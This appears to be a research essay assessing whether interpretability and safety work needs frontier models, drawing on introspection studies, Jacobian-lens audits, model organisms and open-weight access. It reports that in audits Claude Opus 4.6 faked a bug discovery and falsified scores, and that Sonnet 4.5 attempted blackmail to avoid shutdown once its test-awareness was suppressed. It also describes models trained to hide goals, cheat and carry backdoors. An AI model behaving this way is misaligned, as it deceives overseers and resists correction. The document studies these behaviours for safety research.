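In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote of "sudden, unpredictable changes" in large models. Wei, Tay and colleagues had collected many examples in a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

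One example shows the risk of relying on weaker models. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign. Anyone who had only the earlier models could easily have concluded that a larger model would also need a different design.

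In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as the model grows. Its chance of getting one token right is $e^{-\ell}$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the chance of success is roughly

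$$\left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{L} = e^{-L\ell},$$

treating the tokens as independent. In the following example, the answer has ten tokens, each model is ten times as large as the one before, and the loss halves at each step.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Accuracy on one token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
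| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

Accuracy on a single token improves steadily, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for the two smallest models and then rises sharply. A small test can also make the ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would very probably score zero on a 200-question test and seem to lack the ability completely.

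Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

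Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't predict the model size at which a score will rise sharply.

Later studies found jumps that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. Performance still improved only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticised a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to look for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the median step from one model size to the next. Four models that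 score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting point. Their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced jumps in ability to the moment in training when a model learns the attention pattern a task depends on. A larger model is more likely to learn the pattern on any given run. That paper's experiments used Pythia models with only 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size.

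Some sudden changes are therefore real, and interpretability researchers have explained some of them in very small models, as they did with induction heads. The third step depends less on whether an ability arrives suddenly than on whether weaker models lack it altogether. If the jump came from the scoring, weaker models have a partial version of the ability that researchers can study. A real jump may still happen later in models behind the frontier. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that better training data could lower the thresholds. Training on written instructions had seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but smaller models of another design soon benefited from it too.

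### Whether models can report on their own states

A model that could accurately report its internal states might do some of interpretability researchers' work for them, though this ability, called introspection, might also help it deceive people more skilfully. Anthropic's experiments on introspection are some of the best evidence that an interesting internal ability appears as models become more capable.

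A language model can describe its thoughts convincingly without examining anything, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the model detected the change. To find a direction for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one while adding the direction to its residual stream.

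A trial counted as a success if the model coherently answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best and succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Failures were often odd, as when a model injected with "ocean" denied that there was any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

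Among the other seven models, success did not closely follow capability. The base models, which had not gone through post-training, did no better with an injection than without one. Some unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better than their released versions. Lindsey could not tell whether the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1 came from pre-training, post-training or both, so the results are weaker evidence about capability than the ranking makes them seem.

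Outside researchers could not access the internals of these Claude models, but within months they found similar behaviour in models that anyone can download. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reproduced it in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 32 billion (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026). They noted that, taken at face value, their results would make Llama considerably better at introspection than the Claude model Lindsey tested.

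Lindsey's test has only two kinds of trial, normal and injected, so a model could pass it by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Both models often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the text, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

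This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but it leaves open whether Claude would do better. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected over it, so they do not simply mistake the injection for text. But that is a different test, and only someone with access to Claude's internals can run the three-way version on Claude.

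The most detailed explanation of the ability comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which a team that included Anthropic researchers studied the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. A group of "gate" features promotes the answer "No" by default. When researchers inject a concept, features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

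The team also investigated when models acquire the ability, using OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. Neither the base model nor the version trained on example answers could tell injections from normal trials. The ability appeared after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. Refusal training seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A change in post-training can thus change the detection rate by more than the full range Lindsey found among Claude models.

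Asking the model can fail to reveal the ability. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the start of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. The probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Inside the model, "yes" became highly probable in the later layers, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. When the researchers added a document explaining how such introspection might work, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, compared with 0.8% without one. They needed internal access to see the suppression, but the model was far from the frontier.

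Even smaller models can do a simpler version of the task. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that yes-or-no answers from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were uninformative, because an injection made the model more likely to say yes to any question. But when they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model could identify that sentence up to 88% of the time. In a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), models with 2 billion parameters or more did better than chance, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama did not.

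They then trained the small Llama on examples of the task. Its average accuracy with ten sentences rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model reached only 28.3% after the same training. Size therefore helps a model acquire this ability without such training, but a small model can be taught it. But picking the altered sentence is much easier than naming an injected concept, so a 1-billion-parameter model is not yet a substitute for Opus 4.1.

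Anthropic discovered the effect early because it had access to capable models, but the work that explained the effect and showed that the test was weak used open-weight models.

### What audits have found inside Claude

An audit is harder to do on a substitute model, because it tests whether a particular model is safe to release. In 2024, Anthropic found features for secrecy and treachery in Claude 3 Sonnet but did not show that they were useful in practice. By 2026, it was reading its models' internal states in cases from its pre-release audits.

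The method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, and average the result over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

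Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's output matrix turns that into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, even if it never outputs them in this case. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such words can describe. The lens needs no training, unlike a sparse autoencoder, and no labelled examples, unlike a linear probe.

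The researchers used the lens on transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" ranked high in the reading where the model changed course, and "fake" ranked high where it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text contained any word about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of scores when it should have improved the system, and "manipulation" ranked high as it typed the false numbers. These readings fit the events well, but the researchers already knew what the model had done, so the readings are weaker evidence that the lens would reveal misconduct nobody had noticed.

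An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 better illustrates what an audit can gain. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it said that the situation was a test, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early in the prompt.

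The researchers removed the directions for such words and ran the scenario again. The model called it a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still declined, saying blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour depended partly, but not mainly, on recognising the test. The researchers had used readings of the same six prompts to choose which words to remove, so the size of the effect may differ in other tests.

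This is the best evidence for the third step. The 2023 essay predicted models that would pass hard tests without necessarily being safe. Here, the result of a behavioural test changed when researchers altered the model's representation of being tested. A model too weak to recognise the scenario as artificial, or to see the affair as leverage, could not have produced this result. But only the audit requires a model that capable. Researchers could develop and test the lens on other models, and the calculation needs only weights, some text and moderate computing power.

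There is also no good evidence that the J-space itself appears only at large scale. Anthropic's researchers studied it mainly in large production models and say they do not know how it changes with size. The LessWrong post *small models have a global workspace* describes an independent test for it in five models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as Texas in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the step is in the J-space and the model uses it, replacing it with another should change the answer.

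This failed in all 22 attempts in two GPT-2 models but worked in 38% to 49% of attempts in three Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million parameters, not many more than the larger GPT-2 model's 355 million. It was also no better at answering the questions than the smaller GPT-2 model. The best result came from a model with no post-training. The samples were small, with only eight questions for one of the Qwen3 models, and the two families differ in data, design and vocabulary. The experiment therefore can't establish what produces a J-space, but it shows that this part of the behaviour doesn't require billions of parameters.

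The small models almost never reported the contents of their J-space correctly, and this ability may depend on how capable a model is. In Anthropic's experiments, the ability to report an injected concept was closely connected to the J-space. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between words cut reports of injected thoughts from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads caused no decline. A small model may hold the right information in a usable form but lack whatever a larger model uses to report it.

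There is no obvious theoretical reason to expect a size threshold either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions in which a small change grows from layer to layer and has similar effects across positions and contexts. The analysis correctly predicted how the lens would respond in a toy transformer.

### Dangers planted on purpose

The 2023 essay also describes a way to study dangers that weak models do not develop by themselves. Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into small models "not capable enough to be dangerous" and measure how the traits vary with scale, so that it could anticipate them in larger models. It did not plan to do this with models that could cause serious harm. Researchers now call a model trained to have such a trait a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease.

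The plan is in some tension with the essay's claim that progress on the most serious dangers may be intractable without systems near human level. The two are compatible only if planted traits can teach researchers some, but not all, of what they need to know about real ones. How well planted traits can substitute for real ones depends on how closely they resemble them inside the model.

Anthropic's J-lens paper examined two model organisms, one of which came from Marks and colleagues. They had trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy these biases while hiding that aim from users. The J-lens readings at the start of its answers contained "reward" and "bias", even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the readings from a comparison model without the hidden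 aim. The older logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, did not show either word.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had built the other by first training a model on artificial documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarding it for success on realistic programming tasks. The model learned to cheat on many of them and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in longer programming work. When the researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as one for code to check credit card numbers, and made its answers begin with "I", the J-lens readings contained words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The readings from a comparison model contained almost no such words.

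A model organism has a great advantage over Opus 4.6 because researchers know which trait they put into it. They can compare the model with a version that lacks the trait and check whether a tool misses the trait. Marks and colleagues built theirs as such a test for teams of auditors.

But the method of planting can itself affect what the lens detects. In the model that learned to cheat, the suspicious words were already common after it had trained on the documents, before it had earned any reward for cheating. Further training strengthened them. Some of what the lens detected may therefore come from the documents about cheating and not from a disposition to cheat. A model that discovered cheating for itself would not have trained on those documents, and the lens might find much less in it.

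The timing of the signals raises a similar doubt. The planted traits were visible at the start of answers to ordinary requests, which would help an auditor. In the Opus 4.6 cases, the telling words appeared around the time the model did something wrong, so those cases do not show whether there was any sign of its tendencies the rest of the time. According to the paper, a model may also carry out well-practised behaviour without using the J-space, so a habit formed over a long period of training could be harder to see than one researchers had recently added.

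The researchers did not compare planted and unprompted forms of the same trait, but the introspection studies suggest a way to do so. The small Llama learned to locate injections because researchers trained it on that exact task, and its internal mechanism could be quite different from Gemma's. OLMo acquired its ability as a side effect of ordinary preference training. When researchers repeated that kind of training, the ability appeared again with every type of training data they tried. Reproducing the conditions under which a trait arises is a better guide to the natural trait than teaching it directly. The cheating model is partly an example of this approach, since its wider misbehaviour developed without anyone training for it.

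This approach brings back some of the need for capable models, because a trait can arise as a side effect only in a model able to develop it. The cheating model was not small, since the researchers read activations as deep as its 75th layer, and the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters has only 62. A weak model can learn almost any narrow behaviour from direct examples, but it probably can't work out how to cheat on a realistic programming task and then extend the lesson to other kinds of misconduct.

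## Who can look inside a large model

If some traits arise only in capable models, researchers need access to those models' internals to explain them. The fourth step of Anthropic's argument is that this access requires an institution that builds frontier models itself. In footnote 5 of its 2023 essay, Anthropic compared building them with only one alternative, using an API. By late 2026, researchers had at least three other options. They could download a model, use one hosted by someone else with its internals exposed, or work inside a lab as outside evaluators.

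### What each kind of access permits

| Access | Probes and steering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | No | No | No |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, on hardware that can run the model | Yes, at high cost | Yes, at higher cost |
| Remote access to internals | Yes | Yes, but training a new one has to happen at the host | Yes, if somebody has trained a transcoder |
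| Outside evaluator at a lab | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement, and difficult if the architecture is secret |
| Employee of the lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |

API users can ask a model about its own states, but they can't compare the answer with its activations.

The methods need vastly different amounts of compute. Steering a model takes hardly more than running it normally. Collecting activations for $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses on each token. DeepMind trained its probe for harmful prompts on 4,046 examples, so $T$ was about 2 million if they averaged 500 tokens. Anthropic trained its autoencoders for a one-layer transformer on 8 billion activation vectors, about 4,000 times as many.

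Researchers must also train the autoencoder. OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million entries. An autoencoder of that size for a layer with 16,000 dimensions has about 500 billion parameters. OpenAI thought a complete dictionary might need billions or trillions of entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*.

Circuit tracing needs a transcoder that covers every layer. In Anthropic's cross-layer design, a feature in a model with $L$ layers needs $(L+1)/2$ output directions on average, or about 50 in a 100-layer model. Once somebody has trained the transcoder, making a graph for one prompt takes little computation.

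These costs are the same for the company that trained the model and for an outside researcher who downloaded it. The outside researcher usually has less money, but a lab can share its tools, as DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Downloading a model is a good substitute for building one only if the model is good enough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the public release of each open model's weights and the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale.

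| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

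Other estimates of the gap are similar or a little longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported estimates of four months from the research group Epoch AI and 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla based its estimate on data about the length of tasks that models can complete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He thought its pre-training was further behind than its post-training, which matters for interpretability because many of a model's concepts presumably form in pre-training.

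The gap also changes quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, three points behind the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

If an ability appears in the best public model, outsiders can probably study something comparable within about half a year. Researchers found introspection in open models, for example, within months of Anthropic's experiments on Claude. But the lag in average scores may not hold for every trait, especially one that comes from a single company's post-training. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which outsiders can't examine.

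The largest open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided among 896 "experts", only 16 of which are used for any given input, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware noted that Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. A university group with one good machine is therefore much more than four months behind.

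The design makes the model harder to study. If inputs are spread evenly across the experts, each expert processes one input in 56. Researchers who want to know what an expert's neurons respond to then need 56 times as much text as they would for a model that uses all its neurons on every input.

### Interpretability on the largest open models

Some outsiders have looked inside large models. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, released a hosted service called Ember, which it described as the first mechanistic interpretability API. Ember offered sparse autoencoders for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so customers could work with the model's features without running the model themselves. Later, in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discussed steering a trillion-parameter model in real time through its internal features.

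Goodfire's boldest result is about single neurons. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A pole seems to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reported similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but left the details to a companion paper.

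Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. He believes neurons generalise from one concept to related ones, and that a seemingly arbitrary mixture usually has a single explanation nobody has noticed. He says the famous neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

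If he is right, researchers with large models have an advantage, because he also reports that bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. But a patient reader can find a theme in many lists of examples, so these explanations need to predict what a neuron does on new text. The claim also seems to conflict with Dravid and colleagues' finding that most neurons become less selective as models grow, although their test could have missed neurons with an abstract theme. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz judged the work important but oversold. Several OpenAI employees called it historic, while interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic.

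Whether or not the theory holds up, Goodfire did this work on models it had not built. Its problem was paying for enough hardware, which researchers can also get by sharing.

### Sharing one copy of a large model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines. Northeastern University developed it with the operators of Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers can use NDIF for free, according to its *Get Started*. The largest model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

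*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can use NDIF to experiment on a model remotely. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a tool called NNsight. The tool records the requested steps, such as "read the activations at layer 40, add this vector, continue", as a graph and sends it to NDIF, which runs the experiment on a model already in memory. According to the project's page, researchers can access activations, gradients and parameters this way.

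That is enough for probes, steering and experiments that copy activations from one prompt to another. Anthropic's Jacobian lens also relies mainly on gradients. Training a new sparse autoencoder is harder. Eight billion activation vectors with 16,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, take up about 256 terabytes. Sending that much data over the internet is impractical, so the training has to happen where the model runs.

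NDIF's largest listed model dates from 2024, so the shared facility is further from the frontier than the best open-weight models are. It also can't host a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Bau (2024) argued in *NDIF resilient ecosystem* that closed models severely limit scientific progress because independent researchers can't examine their internals. A lab could use software like NDIF's to let outsiders experiment on a closed model without giving them a copy. The lab would have to block requests for parameters and probably limit how many activations each user can collect, because both parameters and activations could help someone copy the model.

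### Anthropic's reasons against open weights

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought more capable open-weight models could pose a higher risk than closed ones. Developers have difficulty applying guardrails to open weights or monitoring their use, and they can't withdraw the weights after release.

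His main examples of misuse were cyberattacks and biological attacks. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years. He disagreed with the claim in an open letter by technology companies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. But he wanted tests to determine how dangerous a model is, and he supported making them mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

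Amodei was writing about open-weight models in general. He did not explain why Claude's own weights are closed or discuss interpretability. The same reasons would apply to Claude, but critics also suspect a commercial reason. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, remarked pointedly on who had not signed the letter. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition.

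Amodei's reasons, even if sound, are a much stronger case against giving everybody the weights than against giving a few vetted researchers access to internals on a lab's own machines. Anthropic already gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing, though without the weights.

The reasons for withholding a model's weights also weaken as the model ages. Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is far less capable than models anyone can now download. It looks like a candidate for release by Amodei's standard, unless its design is still a valuable secret. With its weights, outsiders could repeat one of the best-known experiments in the field.

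### Small copies of closed models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a compromise in which the law would require any lab that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it. The lab would train the analog on the same data and then use distillation, which means training it to imitate the large model. The analog would have 0.5–5% of the large model's parameters and come out one to three months later. The researchers, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

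Their best evidence is that researchers can move steering vectors between models. In one experiment, researchers took a vector from a model with 500 million parameters and translated it for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both had a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and the vector cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in the 8-billion-parameter version as vectors made for that model.

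The larger model in these experiments was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The translation also requires fitting a map from one model's internal space to the other's, using the larger model's weights or activations. Outsiders could find a useful vector in the analog, but only the lab could transfer it and check that it works.

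Some of the supporting argument is even weaker. Upadhyay and colleagues cite the toy models of Elhage and colleagues for the idea that larger models gradually give each feature its own direction, but Elhage's team left that question open. Upadhyay's team also credits Bricken and colleagues with matching features between models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, but Bricken's team compared one-layer transformers.

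A very small distilled model can lack much of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives these figures, concludes that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher would probably not keep the same broad abilities. An analog of a model the size of Kimi K3 would have between 14 billion and 140 billion parameters, so the one in the cost estimate would be too small.

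Upadhyay and colleagues accept that behaviour unique to frontier models might not appear in analogs. The analogs would still be valuable for developing tools, because they would share a frontier model's training data, which ordinary open models may not. They would be least useful for studying the dangers in the third step.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An arrangement that began in 2026 goes further by bringing outsiders to the frontier model itself. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, badges, laptops and mostly the same tools and permissions as the company's own risk teams. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

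By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had offices and computers at Anthropic and access to its internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may object to in public. Other evaluators get less access. Those on the lowest of three levels do narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish.

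METR's agreement puts the models' architecture off limits, an exception that matters more for interpretability than for most other work. Researchers can train a linear probe on activation vectors without knowing much about the network that produced them, but to trace a circuit, they need to know the model's parts and how they are connected.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the evaluators can see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data, depending on the task. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse the internals of its models during training runs. This is the clearest counterexample to the fourth step, since Goodfire has never built a frontier model but its researchers will do interpretability on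 one before it is finished.

It is less clear how independent that work will be. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Accenture, Anthropic's first named evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

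OpenAI's programme also falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

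The projects are also short. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mowshowitz also sees a gap across the labs between what they promise and what they do, which he attributes to their need to protect intellectual property. For interpretability, lacking the Slack messages matters less than lacking weights or time. Anthropic's researchers needed large training runs to build the transcoder for Haiku, and a visitor with six weeks would depend on the lab's existing tools.

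### Needing access and needing to build

Someone has to build frontier models before researchers can study their internals, but researchers don't have to work for a model's developer to read its weights.

Some research does require control over training. To find out whether a certain kind of reward makes a model deceptive, a team has to train one version with that reward and another without it. Outsiders can do this by training an open-weight model further, which covers much of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that Anthropic also listed in its footnote. But they can't rerun the pre-training of a frontier model with one thing changed. Most employees of a frontier lab can't do that at full size either, because each run is too expensive, and they are likely to run such comparisons on smaller models.

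Anthropic has backed interpretability at a company that doesn't build frontier models. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's April 2025 funding round. Amodei said then that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making models understandable. The investment fits badly with a strict reading of the footnote, though it doesn't prove that outside access is sufficient.

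A better defence of the fourth step is that access by permission is insecure. The company that owns the model can narrow the task, delay publication or end the agreement, and the researchers most likely to lose access are those who find something embarrassing. An organisation with its own frontier model doesn't need permission. This was a strong practical argument in 2023, since no frontier lab had promised outsiders anything like employee access. Anthropic having a frontier model to open up may also have helped outside researchers, because Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's.

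This defence supports having at least one frontier developer that wants outsiders to look inside its models. It gives other safety organisations no reason to build their own frontier models, as long as that developer continues to give outsiders access.

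## What published interpretability research has used

If interpretability research needs frontier models, as Anthropic argues, people without such models should have produced few of its important results. The 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, which scores papers as frontier-dependent or merely capability-assisted, tested this prediction for AI safety research as a whole.

### How 477 publications scored

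The study covers 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of technical safety research. A version of GPT-5.6 scored each one from 1 to 4 based on its text, its date, the models it used and the best model available at the time, except for 44 that it could not classify.

| Score | Meaning | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
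| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Better models strengthened a result that also held below the frontier | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required an ability, behaviour or access found only at the frontier | 13 | 2.7% |

Of the 104 interpretability papers, 90 (86.5%) scored 1 or 2, and the other 14 scored 3 or 4. The median score was 2. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the highest share of 4s of any field, at 8.9%, so at most nine of the interpretability papers can have scored 4. By this measure, at least 95 of the 104 did not need a frontier model.

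Interpretability depends less on capable models than the rest of safety research does. Outside interpretability, only 217 of 373 papers, or 58%, scored 1 or 2. In research on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% of papers scored 3. According to the study, this is because evaluators study the behaviour of advanced models and so need them, while researchers who study a mechanism can use any model that has it.

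### Highly cited papers and frontier labs

Anthropic would still be largely right if the most influential papers needed frontier models, because a few of these can matter more to a field than hundreds of ordinary ones. The study therefore looked separately at the quarter of papers with the most citations per year. Of the 96 scored papers in this group, 43 scored 1 or 2, 46 scored 3 and 7 scored 4. Their median score was 3, compared with 2 overall, and they include more than half of the 13 frontier-dependent papers.

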